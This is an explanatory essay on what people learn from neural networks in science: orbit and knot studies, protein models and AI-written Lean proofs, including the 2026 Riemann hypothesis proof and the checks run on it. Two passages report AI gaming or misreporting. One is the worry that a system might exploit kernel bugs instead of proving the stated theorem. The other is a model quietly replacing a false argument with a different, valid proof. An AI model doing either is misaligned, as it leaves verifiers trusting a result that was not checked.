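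In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) used a neural network to split a search for formulas into smaller searches. If a result depends on two unknown functions, each with a billion possible formulas, a direct search would have to cover 10¹⁸ combinations. But if a network has a separate part for each function and learns both from the data, a program can search for each part's formula separately, which takes only two billion attempts. The researchers then replaced the network's parts with the formulas.

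Researchers trained a neural network to predict the accelerations of simulated particles that attract or repel each other. One part of the network computed a "message" for each pair of particles, and another part turned the sum of a particle's messages into its acceleration. Nothing required the messages to be forces. For gravity in two dimensions, when each message could contain 100 numbers, the true forces accounted for only 0.4% of the variation in the messages. A penalty that pushed most of the numbers towards zero raised this to 99%. For charged particles the penalty didn't help, but limiting each message to two or three numbers did. So the researchers could read forces from the network largely because they had restricted its messages during training.

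Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, applied the method to the real solar system. They took the positions and velocities of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all, from a NASA database. They trained the network on 30 years of this data and kept another three years for testing. The method worked as follows:

1. For each of the 465 pairs of bodies, the network receives the displacement between them and one adjustable number for each body. It outputs a vector, an amount with a direction.
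2. The second body in the pair gets the same vector reversed, because Newton's third law says that forces are equal and opposite.
3. The network adds up all the vectors for a body and divides the total by the body's adjustable number. By Newton's second law, acceleration is force divided by mass, so the vectors play the role of forces and the adjustable numbers play the role of masses.
4. Training compares the resulting accelerations with the observed ones and adjusts both the weights and the masses. The Sun's mass stays fixed at 1.
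5. A symbolic regression program takes 500 examples of what the trained force part does and searches for a formula that matches them, using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. It scores each formula by how much accuracy it gains for its added length.

The program tested over a hundred million formulas. The one with the best score was Newton's law of gravitation:

F = −G × M₁ × M₂ × **r** / r³

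The displacement **r** has length r, so dividing it by r³ makes the force fall with the square of the distance. Lemos and colleagues then replaced the part of the network that modeled the force with this formula and estimated the masses again. The average error in the masses fell from about 9.1% to 1.6%. The formula also predicted orbits better than the network, whose predictions drifted noticeably after several months.

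Some mass estimates were still poor because a body's mass cancels out of the formula for its own acceleration, so it can be inferred only from the body's effect on others. Mercury and Venus have no moons and affect other bodies only slightly.

Lemos and colleagues found out what the force part of this network computes, which is exactly what Sullivan's critics say is missing for a network that reads digits. Nobody worked out how the network's layers compute it. Because the formula also fitted the real planets, they understood the subject matter as well as one part of the model. But they needed a great deal of physics to find the formula. They built in two of Newton's three laws of motion and trained the network on randomly rotated data, so that it would treat all directions alike. They then had to find only how the force depends on mass and distance, and everyone already knew what the answer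 should be. Lemos and colleagues say that their result was possible only with such assumptions, and that scientists should treat the program's formulas as candidates for further experiments.

Cranmer and colleagues also tried a problem with no known answer. They trained a network on a simulation of dark matter to predict how dense a clump is from the clumps around it, and extracted a new formula from the network. The formula did better than the network on data unlike the training data. It is a real finding, but as with Rydberg's formula before Bohr, the reason it fits is unknown. Because the data came from a simulation, there is also link uncertainty between the formula and the actual universe.

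Later tools have made the method easier to use. *SymTorch* (2026) reports recovering known force laws and the exact solutions of several physical equations from parts of trained networks. *MorphingNet* (2026) uses a network that is itself a formula, so no extraction is needed. It also proposes a modest standard, that a discovered formula should be accurate for the kind of data it came from and consistent with established theory, even if it is not the true one. This is a sensible protection against coincidences, but it would also count against the discoveries physicists would most like to make, formulas that are right where established theory is wrong.

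### A network that predicted orbits without the law

Kepler could predict where a planet would be, and Newton later explained why. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained only to predict orbits would also learn Newton's explanation. They simulated ten million sequences of planets moving around a star and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

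To test whether the network relied on something like Newton's law, the researchers trained it a little further to output forces. If it did, it should have needed few examples. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our solar system, and it predicted the forces at the remaining points poorly.

Vafa and colleagues then trained the network on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression to look for a formula that matched its output. For one sample of systems, the best formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not depend on distance. Four other samples gave four other formulas, none of them sensible. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, so we shouldn't conclude that the network was computing double cosines. The stronger evidence comes from a control in which they gave a simpler model the true masses, positions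 and velocities, and the same search found Newton's law for every sample.

This experiment tests what a network readily learns next, which is close to testing whether it can transfer an idea to another problem. It does not reveal everything the network contains. Vafa and colleagues chose it partly because a probe can recover information from a network but cannot show that the network uses it.

The two studies of orbits do not contradict each other, because their set-ups differed in almost every respect:

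| | Lemos and colleagues | Vafa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 30 years of one real solar system | Ten million simulated sequences |
| Input | Displacements between pairs of bodies | A sequence of positions, as labels |
| Training task | Predict accelerations | Predict the next position |
| Physics built in | Newton's second and third laws | None |
| Formula fitted to | The part that computes forces | Forces the network gave after more training |
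| Formula found | Newton's law of gravitation | A different, senseless one for each sample |

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, tried to find out which differences mattered. One difference was that Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, and given every bin its own label. At the start of training, the network's representations of neighbouring bins were no more alike than those of distant ones. Even after training, the best weighted sum of the numbers representing a bin accounted for only 86% of the variation in its true position. Liu and colleagues argue that a network that represents positions this poorly cannot work out distances, which Newton's law requires, though they grant that it might store positions more accurately in a more complicated form.

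The researchers then trained networks on exact coordinates instead of labels, adding noise so that small errors would not build up. These networks predicted orbits better, but those that could look back at 100 earlier positions still did not arrive at Newton's law. A probe recovered the measurements of each planet's ellipse almost perfectly and the forces less well. The networks seemed to be fitting an ellipse to the past positions and continuing the curve, as Kepler might have.

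The result reversed when a network could see only two positions. It then had very little of the curve to fit, but two positions are enough for Newton's method:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

If a planet's coordinate was 10 and is now 12, the first two terms give 14, its next coordinate if its speed stayed the same. If the last term is −1, the next coordinate is 13. A network given both positions therefore needs only the acceleration, which depends on the force, to predict the next one. In these networks, a probe recovered the forces with an accuracy of 0.999 out of 1, but was less accurate for the ellipses.

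The networks that fitted ellipses predicted orbits more accurately. Somebody who chose a network by its predictions would have chosen Kepler's approach and missed the forces. Planets do follow ellipses very closely, but Kepler's approach wouldn't help with a falling apple.

Liu and colleagues present their changes as minimal, and these changes are smaller than building in Newton's laws of motion. But they showed the network two positions because they knew Newton's mechanics needs two, and they looked for forces because they already knew about forces. They acknowledge that probing requires such knowledge. A seventeenth-century astronomer could not have learned from their networks which of the two ideas to look for.

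### A theorem about knots

Mathematicians have an advantage over physicists here. If someone proves a pattern that a network found, it no longer matters how the network found it or whether its training data were typical.

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space, like a tangled piece of string with its ends joined. Mathematicians describe knots with invariants, quantities that stay the same when someone pulls the loop into a different shape. Some invariants come from algebra, including a whole number called the signature. Others come from the geometry of the space around the knot. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) suspected an undiscovered connection between the two kinds. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, they trained a network to predict the signature from about a dozen geometric invariants, using 2.7 million knots. It was right 78% of the time,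 which indicated that a connection existed.

The researchers looked for the inputs the network relied on by using the measure behind basic saliency maps, which was easier to check in this case. Three inputs stood out, and a new network given only those three did almost as well as the first.

The three numbers describe the surface of a tube around the knot. Cut open and laid flat, the surface is a parallelogram. One side, λ, runs along the knot and the other, μ, runs around the tube. Two of the numbers give the direction and length of μ, and the third is the length of λ. The mathematicians combined them into a new quantity, the natural slope, which measures how far the parallelogram is from being a rectangle:

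slope = λ × (the part of μ that runs parallel to λ) / (length of μ)²

In general, a hyperbolic knot's slope is close to twice its signature. *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021) gives the measurements for several knots. For one with twelve crossings, λ is 27.72, the part of μ parallel to it is −1.284 and the part at right angles is 0.515. The square of μ's length is 1.284² + 0.515², or about 1.91, so the slope is 27.72 × (−1.284) / 1.91, or about −18.6. The signature is −8, and twice that is −16. For a simpler knot, the slope is 1.8 and the signature is 0.

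The mathematicians first conjectured that the gap between the two could never exceed a fixed multiple of the knot's volume plus a constant. (The volume is that of the space around the knot, measured in a curved geometry.) Several large collections of knots supported this, but it was false. They constructed counterexamples by twisting strands together in a particular way, and then proved a corrected version:

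|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume / (injectivity radius)³

Roughly, the injectivity radius measures how narrow the space around the knot becomes. It is rarely very small, so the gap is usually modest.

Here people came to understand the subject matter without needing to know how the network's layers worked. The mathematicians had to supply the list of invariants, the natural slope, the counterexamples and the proof, in which the network played no part. They could do this because the network pointed to quantities that already had names.

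DeepMind (2021), whose researchers took part in the project, announced that the machine learning model had revealed the connection and that the company had guided one of the mathematicians to the new quantity. In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2021) divides the project into eleven steps and finds machine learning in only two of them. He thinks descriptions like DeepMind's exaggerate. He points out that the slope alone predicts the signature with 78% accuracy, the same as all the original inputs together. With so few inputs and so many examples, he argues, conventional statistics would probably have been enough.

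He may well be right, although nobody seems to have found the connection that way beforehand. If he is, the case gives mathematicians little reason to prefer neural networks, but people did learn something from one. It also suggests that the easier a pattern is to extract from a network, the less people may need the network to find it.

A second result by the same team answers that worry better. It concerns pairs of permutations, which are ways of rearranging a list. Each pair has a short polynomial and a graph that can have hundreds of thousands of points. Mathematicians had conjectured for 40 years that the graph determines the polynomial. Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict the polynomial from the graph, then looked for the parts of the graph that most affected its answer. Connections called extremal reflections appeared in those parts more often than expected, though nobody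 had labelled them for the network. This led the team's mathematicians to a way of splitting the graph into two pieces, and they proved that one such split always gives the polynomial. They also tested a stronger claim, that every such split gives it, on about three million graphs. The claim held for all of them, but they had not proved it.

Davis accepts that simpler statistics would not have worked and that the network gave the mathematicians information they had not anticipated. He also notes how much they had to know to design the network, choose its inputs and interpret the result. They did not know that these connections would matter, but they recognized them when they saw them.

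### A structure without the reasons for it

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a complicated shape, which largely determines what the protein does. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids, and King reports that its database contains predictions for more than 200 million proteins. He cites AlphaFold 2 as the most prominent example of a network that often predicts accurately without the explicit theories scientists have traditionally used.

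A biologist can understand this output well. If the predicted shape has a pocket that fits a certain drug, she may be able to explain why the drug works. But the prediction doesn't explain why the chain folds into that shape. Beisbart argues in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* that understanding why something is so requires a correct explanation, a justified acceptance of it and the ability to draw inferences from it. A network might contain such an explanation, but scientists typically don't know whether it does, so they can neither accept the explanation nor use it. His conclusion applies to someone who has only the network's answers, and he allows that scientists can learn a great deal by using a network as part of a larger investigation, as the knot theorists did.

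Researchers know something about how structure predictors reach their answers. AlphaFold compares a protein with its relatives in other species. If two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes with a matching mutation in the other, so positions that change together are probably close together in the folded protein. Biologists knew this before AlphaFold, and its designers relied on it. In 2022, James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov tested whether AlphaFold had learned anything more. They gave it candidate shapes without the related sequences, and it was good at telling accurate shapes from inaccurate ones. They concluded that it had learned an approximate energy function, a way of scoring how physically plausible a shape is, and that it uses the related sequences mainly to find a good starting point.

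This mechanism is plausible but much less specific than the formula for gravity. Nobody has written down the energy function that AlphaFold is supposed to have learned, and other ways of scoring shapes might pass the same test.

Protein language models seem to rely more on memory. They learn from sequences alone, by predicting hidden amino acids. In 2024, Zhidian Zhang and colleagues studied how one of them, ESM-2, detects which parts of a protein touch. They found that it often needed only short stretches of the sequence around the two parts. This suggests that it had stored which short patterns tend to occur together, rather than working out how the whole chain folds. Someone who knows this can expect the model to do badly on proteins with few relatives in its training data, just as Pomerleau could predict failures once he knew about the grass.

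### Features that match known biology

In 2024, Elana Simon and James Zou trained sparse autoencoders to extract features from ESM-2, a protein language model, and compared the features with labels in a protein database. Up to 2,548 features in a single layer matched known concepts, such as binding sites. At most 46 individual neurons in a layer matched any, which fits the idea that the model represents most concepts in superposition, as overlapping combinations of neurons. Some features were also active where the database seemed to lack a label, so they could help biologists fill in missing ones.

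In 2025 the Arc Institute released Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from all kinds of organisms. Researchers there studied it with Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability. One of the features they found was active on stretches of virus DNA that had become part of a bacterium's own. It was also active on short pieces of DNA that bacteria copy from viruses and keep as a record of past infections. A biologist can recognise that both kinds of DNA come from viruses.

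These results are good evidence that the models have picked up real biology, but they are biased towards biology that people already know. A method that compares features with a database can only confirm concepts in the database. The unmatched features may be meaningless or may be what Boge would call the work of an Actually Smart Hans, and the comparison can't distinguish these possibilities. Filling a gap in a database is useful, but it only applies a known concept to another protein. A match also doesn't show that the model uses the feature; showing that would take an intervention.

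### A claimed biomarker for Alzheimer's disease

In January 2026, Goodfire and the biotechnology company Prima Mente claimed to have identified a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease by interpreting a model. Goodfire later claimed that this was the first major finding in the natural sciences obtained by reverse-engineering a foundation model, a large model trained for general use.

Prima Mente's model, Pleiades, reads fragments of DNA that dying cells release into the blood, along with the chemical marks on them. Researchers used it to distinguish people with Alzheimer's from people without it. When they examined the model, they found that it relied heavily on the length of the fragments. They then built a simpler classifier around fragment length and reported that it also worked on a separate group of people.

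A pattern that existed only in the first group would probably have failed the second test, so passing it is some evidence that the pattern holds more widely. Interpretation can also be useful when a model already predicts well, because once people know that the model goes by the length of the fragments, any laboratory can test that simple pattern without the model.

But fragment length also depends on factors besides Alzheimer's, such as how a laboratory collects and stores the blood. If patients gave blood at one clinic and healthy volunteers at another, a model could learn to tell the clinics apart, much as Pomerleau's network learned to follow the grass. It could also rely on differences in age or other illnesses. To rule this out, researchers would have to collect all samples the same way and include people with other kinds of dementia. If doctors are to use the test before symptoms appear,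 researchers would also have to follow people who are still healthy. Independent laboratories would need to repeat the result.

Cancer researchers were already using the length of DNA fragments to detect tumours, which helped the companies recognise the answer. If the finding holds up, people will know which property of the blood sample the model relies on. They will know less about the disease, because somebody would still have to discover which cells the fragments come from and why Alzheimer's changes their length.

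## Case studies of computer-checked proofs found by AI

The mathematicians who used a network to study knots had to prove their theorem themselves. In 2026, AI systems began to write the proofs as well, including proofs for two of the most famous problems in mathematics. Unlike a chess move or a predicted protein shape, a proof contains its own justification, so people can check it and learn from it even if the language model that wrote it remains a black box. But a computer can confirm that a proof is correct even when it is too long or too badly organised for anyone to grasp. People can then be sure that any step is valid and still not understand why the theorem is true.

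### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians first faced this problem in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries always differ. If some maps needed five colours, one of them would have the fewest countries. Appel and Haken showed that this smallest map would have to contain at least one of more than 1,800 arrangements of countries. For each arrangement, a computer confirmed that the map could be shrunk there and that a four-colouring of the smaller map could be extended to the original. The smallest five-colour map would therefore need only four colours, so it cannot exist. The plan of the proof is short enough to explain in a paragraph, but the computer took over a thousand hours to check the cases.

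In 1979, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem meant changing what counts as a proof. A mathematician can survey a traditional proof, reading it through and seeing for herself that the conclusion follows. With the four-colour theorem, she had to trust that a computer had run properly, which Tymoczko thought was closer to relying on an experiment.

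William Thurston, a Fields medallist, saw the dispute differently in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. He thought that few mathematicians doubted the theorem and that they were dissatisfied because they still wanted to understand it. In his view, mathematicians' job is to advance human understanding of mathematics, and proving theorems is only part of that. He had learned this partly from his work on foliations, which divide a space into layers. After he proved a series of major theorems in the 1970s, other mathematicians began to leave the field. He concluded that he had given them answers when they wanted ways of thinking about the subject.

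By 1997, other mathematicians had cut the list to 633 arrangements, but their proof of the four-colour theorem still needed a computer. In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a version in which a general-purpose checking program verified both the argument and the cases. This more reliable check largely answers Tymoczko's objection, but it doesn't address Thurston's.

### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Leonardo de Moura introduced it in 2013 while at Microsoft. A large program translates what the user writes into a very basic logical language. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks every step against a fixed set of rules. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* compares the kernel to an auditor, who can confirm that a company's accounts add up without knowing anything about the business.

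Human referees also have limits. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that no way of packing equal spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. Twelve referees studied it for four years and said they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then led a project to translate the proof into a form a computer could check, which took about 20 years of human work. AI systems now do this kind of translation far faster. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that Anthropic's AI produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

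In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, lists four questions to ask before believing that a computer has checked a theorem. Does the Lean statement match the theorem? Does the code compile, meaning Lean processes all of it without errors? Does it prove that statement and no other? And is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in Lean?

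It is easy to make a mistake in the statement of a theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this statement, though nobody could prove it. Other statements are too long to check at a glance. The start-up Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones. He thinks the strongest evidence that they are right is that Axiom's code proves the theorem. This makes sense, since most errors in the definitions would probably have made the classification false.

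The fourth question became more urgent in 2026. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs, including several in Lean's kernel, and that people worried an AI system might exploit one instead of proving what they had asked for. He had not seen this happen unless somebody had told the system to try. The usual precaution is to check a proof with several kernels written in different programming languages, because a bug in one is unlikely to be in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

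Joachim Breitner had Anthropic's model Claude write a kernel, con-leche, and a proof that con-leche accepts only consistent mathematics, provided that set theory is consistent. De Moura (2026) points out in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the software that turns con-leche into a running program could still have bugs. Breitner therefore also made a version in another programming language.

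In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers at once. Buzzard gives the number as 722, Understanding AI as 706, and Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, as 719. Three papers have since been dropped because of a sign error, which would account for the 719. None of those three had Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 papers that did, but in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but someone who heard only that the paper came with Lean code could easily think the code proved the conjecture.

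### A fluid proof and its translation

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems is to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can blow up, meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that blow-up can happen, along with a Lean version. Hales describes the result as blow-up with forcing, meaning that an outside force acts on the fluid.

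Specialists were already working on blow-up. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), Tristan Buckmaster had posted hours earlier about his own progress with Levent Alpöge, which built on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result than OpenAI's. Specialists can therefore compare OpenAI's proof with other approaches, which should make it easier to see what is new in it.

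Anyone who wants to learn from the proof will read the paper, because few people could learn the idea from the code. But Lean checked only the code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the paper with the code in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* and found that they differ.

Their clearest example is Lemma 8.6. It concerns a function F on a torus, which is a square whose opposite edges join up, and an operation N that measures how fast a function changes in one slanted direction:

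N = (√2 − 1) × (rate of change along y₁) + (rate of change along y₂)

The lemma is about undoing N. To do that, mathematicians break F into waves, each with two whole numbers k₁ and k₂ for its frequencies, and divide the size of each wave by a constant times

(√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂

For k₁ = 5 and k₂ = −2, this number is about 0.071, so dividing by it makes the wave 14 times as large. For k₁ = 12 and k₂ = −5, it is about −0.029, and the wave becomes 34 times as large. Finer waves can grow even more, so undoing N works only if the fine waves in F are tiny to begin with. They are if F is smooth, meaning it has enough derivatives (rates of change, rates of change of those, and so on).

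The paper and the Lean code make different demands on F. If the result has to have m derivatives under control, the two bounds are

paper: size of N⁻¹F up to m derivatives ≤ constant × size of F up to m + 4 derivatives

Lean: size of N⁻¹F up to m derivatives ≤ constant × size of F up to m + 5 derivatives

Each extra derivative shrinks waves of frequency k by a factor of about k, and dividing can undo one such factor. With four extra derivatives, the waves shrink like 1/k³. The number of waves near frequency k grows in proportion to k, so their total behaves like 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, which is finite. The Lean proof uses waves that shrink like 1/k⁴, which is faster than necessary.

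This difference probably doesn't matter for the theorem itself. The functions in the lemma have infinitely many derivatives, so the fifth exists, and the Lean proof reaches its conclusion with the weaker bound. The paper's argument for the stronger bound also seems sound, but Lean did not check it, so a mathematician who needed that bound for another problem would have to rely on the paper.

The mismatch is greater in a second example, a bound on the effect of pressure. The Lean code proves a formula with an additional quantity, using a substantially different argument, and neither formula can easily replace the other.

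Bastounis and colleagues show with a school-level example how an error in a written proof could go undetected, though they do not claim that the written proof discussed here is wrong. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra a false proof of this, which factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, that product is −1, while the polynomial is 1. The model was told to write the argument in Lean, but it returned a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who saw only that the Lean proof compiled might have thought that the false argument had been verified.

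They also prove that faithful translation is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Like the results on finding circuits, this concerns the worst case, and a specialist can still compare one lemma with one piece of code. But somebody has to make that comparison before the certificate can count as evidence for the explanation people read.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann connected the prime numbers with the zeta function, which starts as the sum

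ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the function to values of s for which the sum itself has no finite value. These values are complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part and correspond to points in a plane. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros lie on the line where the real part is ½. If he was right, the number of primes stays close to a known estimate. For example, the estimate for primes below a million is 78,628, and under the hypothesis this can be wrong by at most about 550. The true number is 78,498.

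On 20 November 2026, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced in a four-page note that he and Claude had found a proof. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files, rather than as a conventional paper. The code also proves the same claim for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes leaving a given remainder when divided by a fixed number, such as primes that end in 7.

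thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes much of the note, which gives some idea of the argument. It descends from one that Stepanov used for a simpler counterpart of the hypothesis, where the task is to count the solutions of an equation. The trick is to build a polynomial that is zero at every solution several times over, as (x − 3)² is zero twice over at 3. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats. If it is zero ten times over at each solution, there can be at most ten solutions.

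A polynomial's repeated zeros, where its rate of change is also zero, are hard to imitate with ordinary whole numbers. Alpöge compares the difficulty to differentiating whole numbers. He and Claude had an idea that worked in a simplified setting, and it led them to theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude suggested imitating repetition with a long chain of these lifts. To study the primes up to X, the chain would have √X links, or a thousand for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

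Alpöge wrote that Claude had far outpaced him near the end. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he also said he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered "a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". Mint and others reported that the work had produced over 250,000 pages, but Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that he later called this number a joke. He thought he couldn't produce a readable write-up and had not wanted to attach a poor one to the problem. He said the Lean code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles".

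### Checking 17 million lines

It took about a day to establish that the proof was correct. People had already agreed on a Lean statement of the hypothesis, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe as part of their work on Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. In words, it says:

if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is ½

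The condition about 1 is there because the zeta function is undefined at 1, but Lean has to assign it a value there. Unlike the statement about simple groups, this one is short, and specialists had examined it before there was a proof, so Alpöge could not have adjusted it to suit his code.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran checks on the day of the announcement and published the files so that others could repeat them. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records these results:

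| Check | What it guards against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | Missing or broken steps | No errors |
| List the axioms used | Hidden assumptions | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Compare with Mathlib's statement | Proof of a different theorem | Match |
| Run the official kernel on every file | Invalid steps | All accepted |
| Run nanoda, an independent kernel | Bugs in the official kernel | Accepted in 28 minutes |
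| Run con-leche | Programming errors in other kernels, flaws in Lean's logic | Accepted in about 3 minutes |

An older version of con-leche declined the proof because the proof uses a type of definition that version did not support. Another kernel reached its step limit on five files and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. Two further checks were still running that evening.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that all four of Buzzard's questions had satisfactory answers. By then dozens of people had compiled the code. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, finished his own check the same day.

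Claude helped find the proof and wrote con-leche, and Sutherland and Rubinstein both used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to run the tests. This would be a serious problem if the verdicts were Claude's own opinion of the proof, but they come from ordinary programs that anyone can rerun, several of which other people wrote.

The Association for Human Mathematics objected in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (20 November 2026) that no mathematician could confirm with full certainty that the proof was correct. That is strictly true, but the referees of the sphere-packing proof were only 99% certain after four years. By any ordinary standard, the evidence for the Riemann proof is stronger than the evidence for most published theorems.

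### From code to explanation

The length of the code does not show that people cannot understand the proof. Specialists had understood a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for about three decades before AI translated it into 13 million lines of code. Mehta reports that Axiom translated the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages, into some 16 million lines, or about 2,100 lines per page. At that rate, Alpöge's 17 million lines would correspond to about 8,000 pages. The comparison is rough because the code is untidy and may prove much that mathematicians already knew. An 8,000-page proof would be enormous, but people have written and used works of that size.

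Lean proofs also tend to get shorter after they are first written. Pruning cut an AI-written proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions from about 500,000 lines to 200,000. Alpöge expected his own argument to become far simpler, probably immediately.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) shows how far the explanation had come in the first few days. Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide to the proof on 21 November and a 265-page version on 22 November, both written with the help of AI models. He covers only the zeta function and aims for the style of classical number theory. He deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes, together with two estimates that he proves using published theorems. The main inequality depends on 13 hypotheses, none of which he proves outright. He also works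 through the simplest case in full. On 25 November, he added an entry about a shortened proof, with a separate check of the Lean code.

Unlike the certificate, such a guide divides the proof into parts with purposes, so a reader can see what each part has to achieve before studying how it does so. The guide still has 13 parts to prove, and a reader must accept those on the strength of the Lean code. It may become common for people to understand the outline of a proof and leave some of the details to a computer, as they do with the four-colour theorem. Whether this counts as understanding depends on what the 13 parts contain. If they include the step that makes the primes obey the bound, the reader has learned the plan of the proof but not why it works.

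One way to test whether someone understands a proof would be to ask when its argument fails. In 1936, Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described a function that shares the zeta function's main symmetry but has zeros off the critical line. Any correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis must break down for their function, and someone who understood the proof could point to the step where it does. Alpöge expects the method to extend to a wider family of functions than the code covers. Predicting which functions it will cover would also require understanding the idea, not just reciting the steps.

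On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced a proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Masullo's draft runs to over 900 pages and is, by his own account, far from ready. A proof written by a person can also be long and hard to assess. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) thought it was a bad idea for Vakil to post the news, partly because it led the press to describe a battle between humans and machines.

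### Results that are easier to absorb

The year's first well-known result of this kind came exactly six months earlier, when OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can form at most five such pairs, when they are the corners of two equilateral triangles that share a side. Anyone can understand this question without the preparation that the Riemann hypothesis requires. This makes the result accessible to more people, but a simple question can still have a proof that is hard to absorb. A child can understand the four-colour theorem, for example, but its known proofs rely on computers to check many cases.

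How an AI result reaches specialists probably matters more. In August 2026, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed but found a new partial result about the zeros of the zeta function. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote this up as a paper and recommended that a number theorist validate it. Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman then studied the paper to see how the result related to earlier work, while Claude and another colleague produced a Lean version. The mathematicians therefore started with an argument in ordinary mathematical language and earlier work to connect it with, whereas in November they started with code.

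### Whether a certified answer is enough

Many mathematicians objected to the way Alpöge released his proof, for reasons Thurston would have recognised. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects their reactions from the press. Maksym Radziwiłł told Quanta Magazine that mathematics is about asking "why?" and that the proof does not answer that at all. Andrew Granville told Nature that Alpöge should first have written an explanation people could understand. Brian Conrad told The New York Times that it was outrageous to release a proof without fully understanding it.

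The early release let other people start studying the proof immediately, and Rubinstein had a first guide the next day. But it also left them with the tedious part of the work. Thurston's experience with foliations suggests this could discourage people from entering a field, especially if most of the credit goes to whoever announces the answer.

More broadly, the Association for Human Mathematics accuses AI companies of valuing technical validity above clarity, accountability and understanding. It says the announcement fails to advance mathematical understanding as earlier human work on the problem did. The association could fairly say at the time that nobody understood the proof, but its criticism is less convincing as a judgment of the proof itself, because it was far too early to know what specialists would learn from it.

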